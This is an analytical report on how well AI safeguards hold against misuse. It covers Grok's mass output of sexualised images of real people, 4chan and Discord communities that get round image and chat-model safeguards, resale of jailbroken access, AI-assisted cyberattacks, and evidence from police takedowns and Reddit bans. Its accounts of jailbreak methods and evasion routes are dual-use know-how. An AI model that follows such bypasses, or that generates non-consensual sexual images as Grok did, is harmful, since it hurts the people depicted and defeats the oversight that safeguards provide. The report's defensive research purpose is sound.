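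The case also shows that safeguards that only make abuse harder can do little for a famous victim, because only one person has to get past them and everyone else can share the result. A filter that stopped 99% of attempts might not have protected Swift at all. It could do more for someone whose only likely abuser is a bored classmate or colleague, who may give up after two refusals.

But even that person can get help. Graphika's *Abusing Athletes* reports that users of these 4chan boards also upload photographs of fully dressed women who aren't celebrities and ask for "nudified" versions. Somebody else then makes the image, so the person who asks for it doesn't have to get past any safeguard.

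By the time of the 2026 Winter Olympics, 4chan users were making such images of athletes with unmoderated models on their own computers. They adapted the models with LoRAs, small downloadable files that adjust a model for a particular purpose. Graphika links the change partly to tighter restrictions on mainstream tools. Criminologists call this displacement: offenders move to another place, tool or method when one becomes harder to use.

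A 2024 Anglia Ruskin University study, which Hughes and colleagues cite, found that communities sharing child sexual abuse material were also retraining models, partly to avoid safeguards. In both cases, the most committed people found a way around the restrictions.

### What happened when Grok made it easy

On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature for altering real photographs, according to The Independent. Users could ask Grok's account to undress the person in a picture or put them in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly. Interest surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk, whose company owns Grok and X, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini.

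*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. It then used two AI models to pick out sexualised images of women, with a selection checked by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, made a separate estimate.

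| | Conger and colleagues | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| Period of the estimate | 9 days | About 11 days |
| All Grok images in that period | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| What they counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

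CCDH classed 12,995 of its 20,000 images (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. In a random sample that large, chance would normally shift the percentage by less than one point. The definition matters more, because CCDH counted people in underwear or swimwear, which could include an innocent beach picture. CCDH also isn't a neutral party, since Musk sued it in 2023 over earlier research on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. The newspaper's more cautious figure is still almost two million.

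Neither estimate shows how many of the images depicted real people who hadn't agreed to them, and some users may have altered pictures of themselves. Conger and colleagues found influencers, musicians, and actresses among the women, and also people who appeared to be ordinary X users.

There is also no estimate of how many images were sexualised before the surge. But even if all 311,762 earlier images were sexualised, the later total for women alone would be nearly six times as high. Evidently, many more people were willing to make these images than had been making them through Grok a week earlier.

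### Why this isn't a controlled experiment

There is no comparable count for the 4chan and Telegram groups. The nearest comparison is Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people, which hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. At its average rate of 1.8 million images in nine days, Grok would have passed 43,000 images in a little over five hours. But a video takes more work to make than a still image, and the forum hosted only part of what its members and others produced.

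Hughes and colleagues see the contrast with Grok as evidence that safeguards limit this kind of harm. They distinguish a model that takes significant effort to jailbreak from one that lets any untrained user make such images in bulk. The figures fit that view, but several other things also changed between 2024 and 2026:

- The task was different. Grok altered photographs of people users already had in front of them, while the 4chan competitors were looking for words that would produce an image.
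- Grok came with an audience. It published each picture on a major social network, so a user who wanted to humiliate someone didn't have to post it anywhere.
- A famous person promoted it. The feature had been available for two days before Musk's post, and the surge followed the post.
- AI image tools had improved, and many more people had used one.

"Nudification" apps, which the EU has since banned, were available before Grok's new feature. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, acknowledged this but said none had matched Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform. If Ahmed is right, part of the jump came from convenience and publicity, and Grok might have caused a smaller surge if it had been a separate app with equally weak safeguards.

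Marsh points out in *Sexualized images on X* that sexualized images made with other tools were also a problem on X. A count of Grok's output is therefore an incomplete measure of abuse on the site. Without Grok, some of its users might have made the images with another tool.

X's own restrictions are a closer comparison because they affected the same model on the same site. On 8 or 9 January, depending on the report, X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. On 14 January it added technical limits on undressing people in images. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis, though it still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

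The fall suggests that a small obstacle discouraged many users, but the first obstacle was a payment, not a refusal. Paying also lets a company identify the customer, which may have put some people off. At the same time, public anger was growing, governments had begun investigations, and the novelty may have been wearing off. The newspaper's analysis of image content covered only 1 to 7 January, so it can't show how far the number of sexualised images fell.

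Some use may have moved from public posts to Grok's separate app, which kept producing undressed images of real people after 14 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Anyone who switched to the app would no longer appear in a count of public posts. The victim would still be somewhat better off if the user kept the picture private, but not if the user then posted it.

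X introduced the payment requirement and the filter several days apart. A researcher with X's records could count the sexualised images made each day, including those made in the app, before and after each change, and check how many of the same accounts kept making them. This would help separate the effects of the two changes, although the public anger would still complicate the result.

### Using prices to measure safeguards

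Hughes and colleagues propose judging safeguards by the prices of forbidden outputs, an idea that came from fake nude images advertised for $1 in 2023. They argue that sellers could charge for the images because safeguards stopped most people from making their own.

In a competitive market, the price should roughly cover the seller's costs:

price = computing + (cost of keeping the bypass working ÷ number of images sold) + payment for risk

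The table assumes that computing costs 5 cents an image and that the seller wants 15 cents for the risk.

| All figures invented | Cost of the bypass, per month | Images sold per month | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $400 | 500 | $1.00 |
| Stronger safeguard | $800 | 500 | $1.80 |
| Stronger safeguard, twice the sales | $800 | 1,000 | $1.00 |
| Same safeguard, half the sales | $400 | 250 | $1.80 |

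The price rises when the safeguard improves, as predicted in the proposal. But it stays at $1 if sales double at the same time, and if sales halve, it rises to $1.80 even when the safeguard hasn't changed, so a researcher who sees only the price can't tell whether the safeguard has improved.

The price also depends on the cheapest alternative. If someone can make the image for 30 cents with an uncensored model, a seller with a jailbreak can't charge much more than that, however good the jailbroken model's safeguards are. So low prices could mean that one popular model has weak safeguards, or that every hosted model has strong ones and sellers have stopped using hosted models.

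The 2023 advertisement has this problem because the seller claimed to have built the AI with three partners, so the $1 may have had nothing to do with any company's safeguards. The price list also looks improvised, since bundles of 10 and 50 pictures cost 80 cents per picture, while the largest bundle, 90 pictures for $75, cost about 83 cents per picture. People also often pay for things they could do themselves if they had the time or learned how.

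Asking prices don't prove that anyone bought the images. Image quality has also changed since 2023, so a dollar may now buy a much more convincing fake. If a safeguard worked well enough to make every seller quit, there would be no price to record. Some people also make these images for free, as the 4chan competitors did.

Prices would be more useful alongside the number of sellers and regular tests of how long it takes to bypass each model's safeguards. For hacking services, researchers could also buy the product and check its quality. They can't ethically do that with sexual images of real people, because the purchase would create a new victim. They would have to rely instead on advertisements or on records that police seize from sellers.

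### The rise in AI-assisted attacks in late 2026

In July 2026, the last month in Hughes and colleagues' data, researchers told Axios that three barriers to criminals' use of AI were beginning to fall: restricted access, high costs and little incentive to change tactics (*AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, 2026). Open-weight models were approaching the hacking ability of the leading companies' models, and attackers could use them without a provider monitoring their activity.

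On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on cyberattacks, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* is about agentic frameworks, software that lets an AI model carry out many steps of an attack by itself. Developers originally built these frameworks to test organisations' own defences.

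*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the change largely to the wide availability of these frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The frameworks work faster than a human attacker, search exhaustively and cost little to run. But they gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker lacks, and they exploited no new weaknesses.

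Attackers had the cheap inputs they needed, and attacks that used them increased. The theory that friction keeps volume crime down predicts this when friction falls, though the increase looks like evidence against it. If expensive or unreliable inputs hold back volume crime, cheap and reliable ones should lead to more of it, even without any new hacking technique.

The agency named two sources of AI, open models and resold access, which have different implications for safeguards. An attacker who downloads an open model avoids the safeguards on Claude or ChatGPT entirely, but those safeguards may have worked on the companies' own services and pushed the attacker elsewhere. An attacker who buys resold access may still be using a leading company's model. If so, the company's account checks have failed, and its refusals have either failed too or never applied. Refusals are hard to get right here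 because an honest security tester can make the same requests with the same framework.

Attackers may choose an open model because it is cheap, and would do so even if the leading models never refused. To show that attackers switched because of safeguards, an investigator would need evidence that they had first tried a hosted model and been refused or banned.

Safeguards can prevent some attacks even when the number of attackers rises. Suppose, using invented figures, that there were 200 AI-assisted attackers last year, and that 1,000 people want to try this year because the tools have improved. Without safeguards, all 1,000 would attack. With safeguards on the hosted models, 600 use open models, 150 buy resold access and 250 give up. The number of attackers still rises from 200 to 750, but safeguards have stopped a quarter of those who would otherwise have attacked. The real number who give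 up could be close to zero.

The benefit of safeguards that can be bypassed is likely to shrink as open models improve. A safeguard on one model can hinder an attacker only as much as switching to the next best model would. According to forum members, switching in 2024 and 2025 meant using a slower and much less capable tool. If a free model can now do the same job almost as well, a refusal from Claude may delay an attacker by only an afternoon.

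The size of the rise is also uncertain. Martin's report gives no figures for it, and an increase in AI-assisted attacks could partly reflect existing attackers adopting new tools. Three weeks earlier, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities. Evidence of such a rise may have emerged during those three weeks, or attackers may have been using AI more without breaking into many more organisations.

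The NCSC said ordinary good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks are also noisy, so defenders can detect them easily, although later versions may be stealthier. An organisation that removes a forgotten password or closes an unprotected connection makes an attack harder, even if the attacker uses a model that no provider can control.

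## What police action and bans did to other online criminal markets

Safeguards make a model harder to misuse, but they don't remove the forums and shops where people trade ways around them. Police can seize these sites, and platforms can ban the communities that gather there. The best measurements of the effects of seizures and bans come from other markets, especially the market for booters, which are services that knock websites offline for a fee.

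### Deterrence, displacement and disruption

Crime can fall after a closure because people are afraid, or because they can't find a replacement. It can also carry on somewhere else.

| | What happens | What the data would show |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | People could still offend, but fewer think it is worth the risk | Offending falls even where services still work, mostly among people who heard the warning |
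| Displacement | People go on offending in another place or with another tool | The same people turn up elsewhere, and total crime falls less than activity at the closed site |
| Disruption | People still want to offend but can't for a while, or can't do it as well | Offending falls while services are down and recovers when they return |

Suppose police close a booter whose 1,000 customers each launch one attack a week. A week later, 500 have moved to other booters, 300 are still looking for one and 200 have quit for fear of arrest. The closed site has lost all its business, but attacks have fallen by only 50%. Two months later the 300 have found a new service, and attacks are just 20% below where they started. Measuring only the closed site would make the closure look like a complete success, while counting attacks only in the first week would make it look as if the 300 had also quit.

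Researchers can rarely follow individual offenders like this. They usually have totals and dates, and have to infer the rest.

### Booters, 2016 to 2019

A booter typically charges $10 to $20 a month. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) counted attacks in two ways. For five years, honeypots (computers posing as the badly configured servers that booters exploit) recorded who was under attack. From November 2017, the researchers also recorded the running totals of attacks that most booters display on their websites to attract customers.

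They used an interrupted time series, which estimates how many attacks there would have been without any intervention and compares that with the actual number. In simplified form, their model was:

log(expected weekly attacks) = constant + 0.010 × week number + season + intervention

The coefficient of 0.010 corresponds to growth in attacks of about 1% a week, or 68% a year. The seasonal terms are needed because attacks follow school holidays. The intervention term for the FBI's action in December 2018 was −0.393, which multiplies the expected number of attacks by e^−0.393, or 0.675. A week that would have had 100,000 attacks therefore had about 67,500.

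Five events coincided with a significant fall:

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 weeks without attacks |
| Sentencing of a man linked to the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 weeks |
| Takedown of Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack software, and other events, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 weeks |
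| FBI seizes 15 domains and arrests three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 weeks |

The last column multiplies the size of the fall by its duration. By that measure, the most effective event was the closure of a section of HackForums, a large English-language hacking forum, where booters advertised and customers compared them. The forum's owner closed the section after a phone call from an FBI agent, without any seizure. Some users moved to a new forum, which had fewer than 800 members when it closed in April 2018. The closure of the HackForums section may not explain the whole fall, because police in more than a dozen countries made 34 arrests in a joint action against booter customers in early December 2016, in the middle of those 13 weeks.

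In December 2018, FBI seizures closed two of the three biggest booters. Customers clearly moved to the third, which ended up with about 60% of the market, but total attacks stayed down for ten weeks. Attacks began to grow again in March, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name.

Court cases had no consistent effect on attacks. The operator of another booter, Titanium Stresser, received a two-year sentence in April 2017, but attacks did not fall significantly. The October 2018 sentencing coincided with a large fall, but Collier and colleagues note that other events may have disrupted the market at the time.

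The researchers' method makes chance matches more likely than the table suggests. They looked for periods with unusually few attacks, then matched those periods to events in the news. About a dozen police actions and court cases occurred during the time they modelled, so a random dip in attacks had a fair chance of falling near one.

Differences between countries make it less likely that attacks fell by coincidence. The FBI's seizures had no significant effect on attacks in France, where many customers probably used French-language booters. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell in several countries but rose by 146% in the Netherlands, presumably in revenge against the Dutch police who led the operation. The result for Russia is unclear because the paper reports no significant fall after the FBI's action in its text, but a significant fall of 33% in its table.

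*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) studied the same FBI action using internet traffic records and found a smaller reduction. Collier and colleagues suggest that this is because the study's data ran only from October to January, too short a period to account for seasonal changes. Kopp and colleagues also found that one seized booter had a new domain among the world's million most popular websites within three days. Its operator had registered the domain six months earlier and kept it in reserve.

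From March 2019, the honeypot count of attacks levelled off while the booters' own count kept rising. Collier and colleagues think the booters had switched to a kind of attack that honeypots can't detect. Anyone relying on honeypots alone would have thought the police action worked for longer than it did.

### Warning adverts

From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts to tell young people in Britain who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal.

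The US provides a comparison, because Americans used many of the same English-language services but didn't see the adverts. Collier and colleagues scaled each country's attack numbers to equal 100 in June 2016, then measured the slope of each trend. During 2017 the slope was 3.2 for the UK and 5.3 for the US. During the campaign the American slope rose to 6.8, while the British one fell to −0.1.

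This is the best evidence of deterrence in the booter studies. The adverts didn't shut down any booters, so British customers could buy attacks as easily as before. Collier and colleagues think many newcomers believed that using a booter was more or less legal until they saw the adverts. However, the campaign started within days of the vDOS sentencing, which involved a British teenager, so news coverage of that case may also have deterred people.

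The effect didn't last. British attacks began to climb again in August, and later campaigns in other European countries had mixed results. But *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that the British campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, so police could afford to run one for much longer.

### The takedowns of 2022 and 2023

On 14 December 2022, the FBI, working with British and Dutch police, seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. On 5 May 2023 it seized 13 more, mostly from operators who had come back after the December seizures. Vu and colleagues hosted the page that replaced the seized sites, so they could count the people who tried to return.

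Many operators recovered quickly. Of the 48 booters seized in December, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 seized in May came back, half of them within 42 hours.

Most customers did not return when the booter sites seized in December reopened. The original sites had received 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day, but their replacements settled at around 5,000, even though most had nearly the same name. Customers had to find the new address and register again, and booters were disappearing from search results. Counting reopened sites would therefore have made the operation look much less successful than counting visitors.

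The number of attacks fell after the December seizures and recovered within about six weeks. Vu and colleagues had four sources of data, and their regression results let us compare the raw fall with the fall after allowing for trend and season. The last column gives the equivalent figure for the previous Christmas, when there was no takedown.

| Source | Weekly attacks, before and after | Raw fall | Adjusted fall | Adjusted change, Christmas 2021 |
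|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 to 25,000 | 44% | 39% | −37% |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 to 40,000 | 50% | 43% | +24% (not significant) |
| NETSCOUT, a network security company | 100,000 to 70,000 | 30% | 16% | −18% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | 18% | 13% | −9% (not significant) |

In two of the four sources, attacks fell about as much at Christmas 2021 as after the biggest booter takedown ever attempted. Data from the other two suggest that the takedown had an effect of its own, and NETSCOUT's count reached its lowest point after the seizures. Vu and colleagues treat the measured fall as an upper limit on the takedown's effect, since it may include an ordinary Christmas lull. The May seizures, which did not coincide with Christmas, produced no significant fall in any of the four sources.

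If the reopened booters had lost most of their visitors, the attacks must have come from elsewhere. Two major booters that accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks survived both rounds of seizures. They grew no faster than before, so most of the recovery probably came from small new services or from other ways of attacking.

The NCA also tried to make customers distrust the market by setting up fake booters that showed a warning to people who registered. *Taking Down Booters*, a summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers, explains that customers who know police run some booters will worry about the next one they join. The fake sites drew 7,001 visits over two months and were mostly inactive after about a week. Some HackForums members warned others to avoid them. Vu and colleagues found more fear of arrest on the forum than five years earlier,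 and much less belief that booters were legal, though only a small number of posts discussed the subject.

Some sellers were frightened too. The day after the December seizures, one seller in a chat channel called the business risky and unsustainable and expected more police action. Another later offered a booter's source code for sale. Of the 48 operators, 23 never returned, but most left without explaining why, so fear may not have been the only reason.

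### Drug markets and stolen-data forums

Police action against dark-web drug markets has had shorter or weaker effects. After the FBI closed Silk Road in 2013, trade split among several smaller markets. Operation Onymous closed a number of them at once in 2014. According to Collier and colleagues' summary, Décary-Hétu and Giommoni found that the operation reduced the number of active dealers for about two months, and drug consumption by a smaller amount. It had no visible long-term effect on trade.

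Harsh sentences may have helped online drug markets. Collier and colleagues cite research by Ladegaard that found drug sales appeared to rise after high-profile sentencing, perhaps because the news coverage advertised the markets. Booter attacks sometimes fell after a sentencing and sometimes didn't, so a result from one market can't be assumed to hold in another. A teenager who learns that booting is illegal may stop, but drug buyers already know they are breaking the law.

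In 2017, police in Operation Bayonet tried to use displacement to their advantage. They closed AlphaBay, then a leading market, and its users moved in large numbers to another market, Hansa, unaware that Dutch police were already monitoring it. The rush to Hansa shows that closing AlphaBay displaced a lot of trade. Once the operation became public, buyers and sellers had a reason to distrust whichever market they tried next, but the number of people who joined Hansa doesn't show how much they traded afterwards. To measure the damage to trust, researchers would need to follow sellers to other markets and compare their sales with those of sellers who had never used Hansa.

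Forums for stolen data have reappeared in much the same way. *All the Pieces Matter!* notes that police seized RaidForums in 2022 and BreachForums quickly replaced it. At least two other successors followed, and the FBI later acted against BreachForums too. The appearance of a successor shows that somebody wanted to run a new forum, but not how many members moved there. Even if all of them moved, they might lose the ranks and reputation scores that made strangers willing to trade with them.

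### Communities banned from Reddit

Reddit has closed a jailbreaking forum, but researchers know much more about its earlier bans of hate forums. In 2015 it banned r/fatpeoplehate, which mocked overweight people, and a racist forum. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017) compared members of the two forums with Reddit users who hadn't posted in either. They matched each member to a user with about the same account age, a similar score from other users and a similar number of posts.

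After the ban, 21% of the 22,211 r/fatpeoplehate members stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of matched users in the comparison group, which suggests that the ban caused only about half of the departures. The gap was smaller for the racist forum, at 19% compared with 16%, although its members were also more likely to delete their accounts. Replacement forums appeared immediately, but Reddit banned some and the rest died out within weeks.

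Members who stayed on Reddit reduced their use of the hateful words the researchers tracked by at least 80%. Many moved to other Reddit forums, where hate speech didn't rise noticeably. Volunteer moderators may have helped. *The Aftermath of Disbanding an Online Hateful Community* (2018) describes how the moderators of r/fatlogic, a similar forum, made it private for a few days because they couldn't cope with the new arrivals and feared it would be banned too.

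The 80% figure is hard to interpret because it includes posts in the banned forums. If a member writes 50 slurs a week in a banned forum and 10 elsewhere, the ban cuts the total by 83% even if the member behaves as before everywhere else. *Can hate speech be banned online?* (Di Lizia and Shevchenko, 2026) avoided this problem by counting only comments outside the banned forums. It studied Reddit's ban of about 2,000 forums in June 2020 and found about 20% fewer slurs in those comments, which is a smaller change but better evidence that people behaved differently.

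They also found that the banned forums' most active users then wrote 10% more comments elsewhere on Reddit, whereas the 2015 bans drove some members away. The same ban can have both effects if some people leave and the rest post more. Neither study followed people who left for other websites.

Some users of banned Reddit communities moved to Voat, a similar site with looser rules. Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, counted posts and comments in matching Voat communities for 90 days before and after several Reddit bans. The count rose from 180 to 46,750 for r/fatpeoplehate and from 3,727 to 36,051 for GreatAwakening, a forum for the QAnon conspiracy theory.

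People who move to a new site often post about it, but these posts are a poor measure of migration. In the r/fatpeoplehate community on Voat, the share of posts about moving between platforms fell from 3.8% to 0.6% after the ban. Total posts grew so much that the number about moving must still have risen, from about 7 to about 260. Software that searched for explicit talk of migration missed 87% of the posts about it, and four out of five posts it flagged were false positives. Ahmed didn't match accounts across the two sites, so the counts don't measure how many people moved. For a third community, CringeAnarchy, activity on Voat began to rise before Reddit's ban, so the ban can't have caused all of the increase.

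### Kiwi Farms

Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members harass people online and offline, had its own website, so no single company could delete it. In September 2022, after a public campaign, the internet company Cloudflare stopped protecting it from cyberattacks. Several other companies also withdrew their services, and the forum went offline for about a week in September and another in October.

Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023) found in *No Easy Way Out* that by the end of the year Kiwi Farms had about half as many posts and active users as before the disruption. Members moved to Telegram during the outages and returned soon after the forum came back online. Activity at its main rival didn't change significantly, so most of the displacement was within the forum's own channels. Web searches for the forum rose sevenfold when Cloudflare acted, and nearly 1,500 newcomers joined in the following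 months. Newcomers' posts were more toxic than those of existing members for the first few weeks.

About 87% of casual members left, compared with half of the core members, who had written most of the posts. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of the shutdown. They seem to include everyone who had posted since 2013, so a person who lost interest in 2016 would be counted as leaving in 2022. To correct for this, the researchers could have chosen an ordinary date, such as September 2021, and counted how many earlier members never posted after it.

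The halving of total activity doesn't have that problem, but Vu and colleagues report that activity returned to its earlier level at some point after the study period. The forum then faced further attacks and interruptions, and in mid-2023 it moved mainly to the dark web.

### When the effects lasted longer

The NCA's adverts worked on people who were just starting to look for a booter. Visitors to the seized booters also seem to have been inexperienced, since only about 2% of visits came through a public proxy that hid the user's address, and none came through Tor, the usual route to the dark web. Milder measures can also keep newcomers out. When Reddit "quarantined" forums, putting them behind a warning instead of closing them, far fewer people joined but existing members hardly changed their behaviour, according to research that Ahmed cites. Losing newcomers would hurt a market that depends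 on them more than one with loyal regulars.

The booter market depends on a few suppliers, because some booters only resell another booter's attacks. Several small ones disappeared after police closed Webstresser, probably because it had been supplying them. This concentration helps the police only if they reach the main suppliers. Collier and colleagues predicted in 2019 that closing the booter with 60% of the market would be especially disruptive. The 2022 operation closed far more sites than the 2018 one but missed two of the largest, and attacks recovered sooner.

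A new domain is cheap, and some operators keep spares, but payment services are harder to replace. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had used it switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. The rest may have bought attacks from another booter, and vDOS probably still made a profit until police arrested its operators. Kiwi Farms had trouble replacing its protection against attacks, but its operator kept finding new suppliers and eventually built his own system. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson conclude that cutting off services one by one is unlikely to work while a determined operator remains free to restore them.

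The booter data don't show that the second takedown did more damage than the first. By May 2023, operators needed a median of two hours to put a newly registered domain online, down from eight in December 2022. The comparison is slightly unfair to the police, because the 23 operators who quit after December weren't there to close in May, so the second round hit a more committed group. Vu and colleagues suggest that it might take more rounds to wear these operators down. Police seized another 27 booters in December 2024 and identified 300 users for further action, but the study's attack records end in June 2023, too early to show whether the pressure eventually worked.

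## Which measures slow the spread of jailbreaks

Police experience with other criminal markets is a good guide to only some parts of the jailbreak trade. Customers of a booter lose the computers that carried out their attacks when police seize it, but readers who saved a jailbreak can keep using it after a moderator deletes it from a forum.

### How far the comparison with other markets holds

A wrapper service closely resembles a booter because it has a website, a way to take payments and suppliers that can cut it off. A free prompt has none of these and needs no server. Anyone can copy it for free, and posting it is often lawful.

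However, an AI provider can stop every copy of a jailbreak prompt from working at once by blocking the technique it uses, which no police force can do to a drug or a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). The block also disables copies saved by people the police could never have found, whereas deleting the original post leaves all saved copies working.

A provider can block a jailbreak only on its own service. In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that handles reports of software flaws, published a notice titled *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*. It described one jailbreak that worked on eight companies' chatbots and another that worked on seven, with almost no change in wording. Each company had to block them separately. If each of eight companies had an 80% chance of blocking a jailbreak within a month, independently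 of the others, the chance that all eight would succeed would be only about 17% (0.8⁸), and a user needs only one chatbot on which it still works. Nobody can block jailbreaks on a copy of an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded.

### Closing a community

Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak in December 2025. The technology news site PiunikaWeb reported that the forum had more than 229,000 users. It had about 13,500 when Shen and colleagues collected prompts there in 2023. A notice on the forum's page said it had broken Rule 8, which covers interfering with the normal use of Reddit. One X user complained that Reddit had given no warning.

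Rule 8 seems an odd basis for the ban, since jailbreaks interfere with chatbots rather than with Reddit. Some people speculated that Reddit was protecting its data-sharing deals with companies such as OpenAI, but PiunikaWeb offers no evidence for this. The RoboRhythms blog post *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement* points out that Reddit took most of its actions against forums in 2024 to enforce its own policies rather than to comply with government requests. That makes a government order less likely but doesn't explain what Reddit objected to.

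Within hours of the ban, PiunikaWeb reported that displaced members were filling Discord servers and that some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms. It gave no figures, and nobody appears to have measured the ban's effect since. Even if just 5% of the members moved to Discord, that would be more than 11,000 people, enough to fill several servers. The other 95% might include people who had given up jailbreaking, found prompts elsewhere, or stopped reading the forum years earlier.

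Reddit's earlier bans are only a rough guide to how well bans would slow the spread of jailbreaks. After Reddit closed nearly 7,000 forums in 2020, the number of users posting hateful content fell by 18%, according to The Verge's *Reddit reports 18 percent reduction in hateful content*. That is Reddit's own figure and covers only Reddit. The drop can still count as a success, because hateful comments hurt people where they are posted, and removing them from a large site helps even if the people who wrote them go elsewhere. But a jailbreak does its harm through a chatbot, so removing every jailbreak from Reddit would prevent no harm if the same people found prompts just as quickly on Discord.

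After a community is banned, newcomers probably find jailbreaks more slowly, because they need an invitation to a Discord server and a web search is less likely to lead them to one. Even a short delay matters when jailbreaks stop working within days. If a prompt works for five days and a novice hears about it three days later because of the ban, the novice loses 60% of the time in which it works. Experienced users, who already know where else to look, would lose much less.

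The ban also deprived defenders of a source of information, since AI companies' staff and outside researchers could read r/ChatGPTJailbreak without an invitation. A platform could instead discourage newcomers by putting a forum behind a warning page, as Reddit has done with other communities, which would still let defenders read it.

### Watching public communities and patching quickly

A provider can read jailbreak forums, test the prompts posted there and block the ones that work. Anyone who posts a jailbreak publicly therefore risks having it blocked. The Discord members who asked others to keep their prompts off public sites understood this risk.

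There is good evidence that a provider can block a known technique. OpenAI did so in November 2023, and Anthropic did so with a new filter after Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic, researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were extremely strong.

The new filter also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably innocent, and calls this a safety margin. It had already made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. With this margin, a user who finds a small gap in the filter may get only an answer that Anthropic considers low-risk.

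This problem mostly affects honest users because they far outnumber attackers. Suppose programmers send a million requests a day and 100 come from attackers. A filter that catches 99% of the attackers' requests and wrongly stops 1% of the others will block 99 malicious requests and about 10,000 innocent ones. Anthropic reduces the disruption by passing blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the programmer doesn't have to start again elsewhere.

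Some patches may reduce a model's usefulness more than they reduce risk. Moussouris, who runs a security company and read the US government's report on the Fable 5 jailbreak, argued that the prompts worked because they were requests a defender would make. In remarks that Willison quoted, Moussouris said that a company can't remove a model's ability to answer such requests without making it worse at fixing bugs and checking the fixes.

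Anthropic's tests support this argument. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. If these results are right, attackers lost little when Anthropic blocked the technique on Fable 5. But Anthropic was trying to get the government's restrictions lifted at the time, so it had a reason to play down the danger. The seriousness of the jailbreak was still in dispute when the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reviewed the episode in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026).

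Users can often get around a patch by rewording the prompt, as Shen and colleagues did in 2023. Newer methods may be even harder to block. SecurityWeek reported that Pliny attributed the June results on Fable 5 to prompting that used several AI agents. If the agents write new wording for each attempt, the provider can't rely on blocking popular prompts.

### Deciding what to patch first

Providers also need to decide which jailbreaks are urgent. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It adds up scores for four things:

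- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth: how many different targets or types of attack it works for.
- Ease of weaponization: how little work and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can get hold of it.

A jailbreak that adds no capability is rated CJS-0, however many people use it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software disclosed in December 2021. The example assumes that nothing else could find the flaw that month, so a jailbreak that led a model to find it then would be severe. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

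Under this scheme, a jailbreak is rated as more severe if it has spread. A public jailbreak gets the full score for discoverability, while one that a trusted person keeps confidential may get zero. CNAS proposes a similar measure called diffusion, and distinguishes between publishing a technique and publishing a prompt that people can paste.

It makes sense for a provider to hurry when thousands of people can already use a jailbreak. But if one researcher reports a jailbreak privately and another posts an equally powerful one on Reddit, the public one will score higher and may get a faster fix. If researchers notice this, some may conclude that publishing is the best way to get a provider's attention.

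### Bounties and private reports

In coordinated disclosure, the discoverer reports a jailbreak privately before publishing it, as happened with the two jailbreaks from April 2025. The CERT Coordination Center told Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI about them 50 days before publication, Meta 38 days before and X 17 days before. The public notice described both methods in general terms but didn't include a prompt to paste, so it warned outsiders, but novices would still have to write a prompt themselves.

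The notice doesn't establish which companies fixed the problem. It states that "various affected vendors" made statements and changed their services, but it records a statement only from DeepSeek, which thanked the reporters and called the problem a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture. The other six companies had not sent one.

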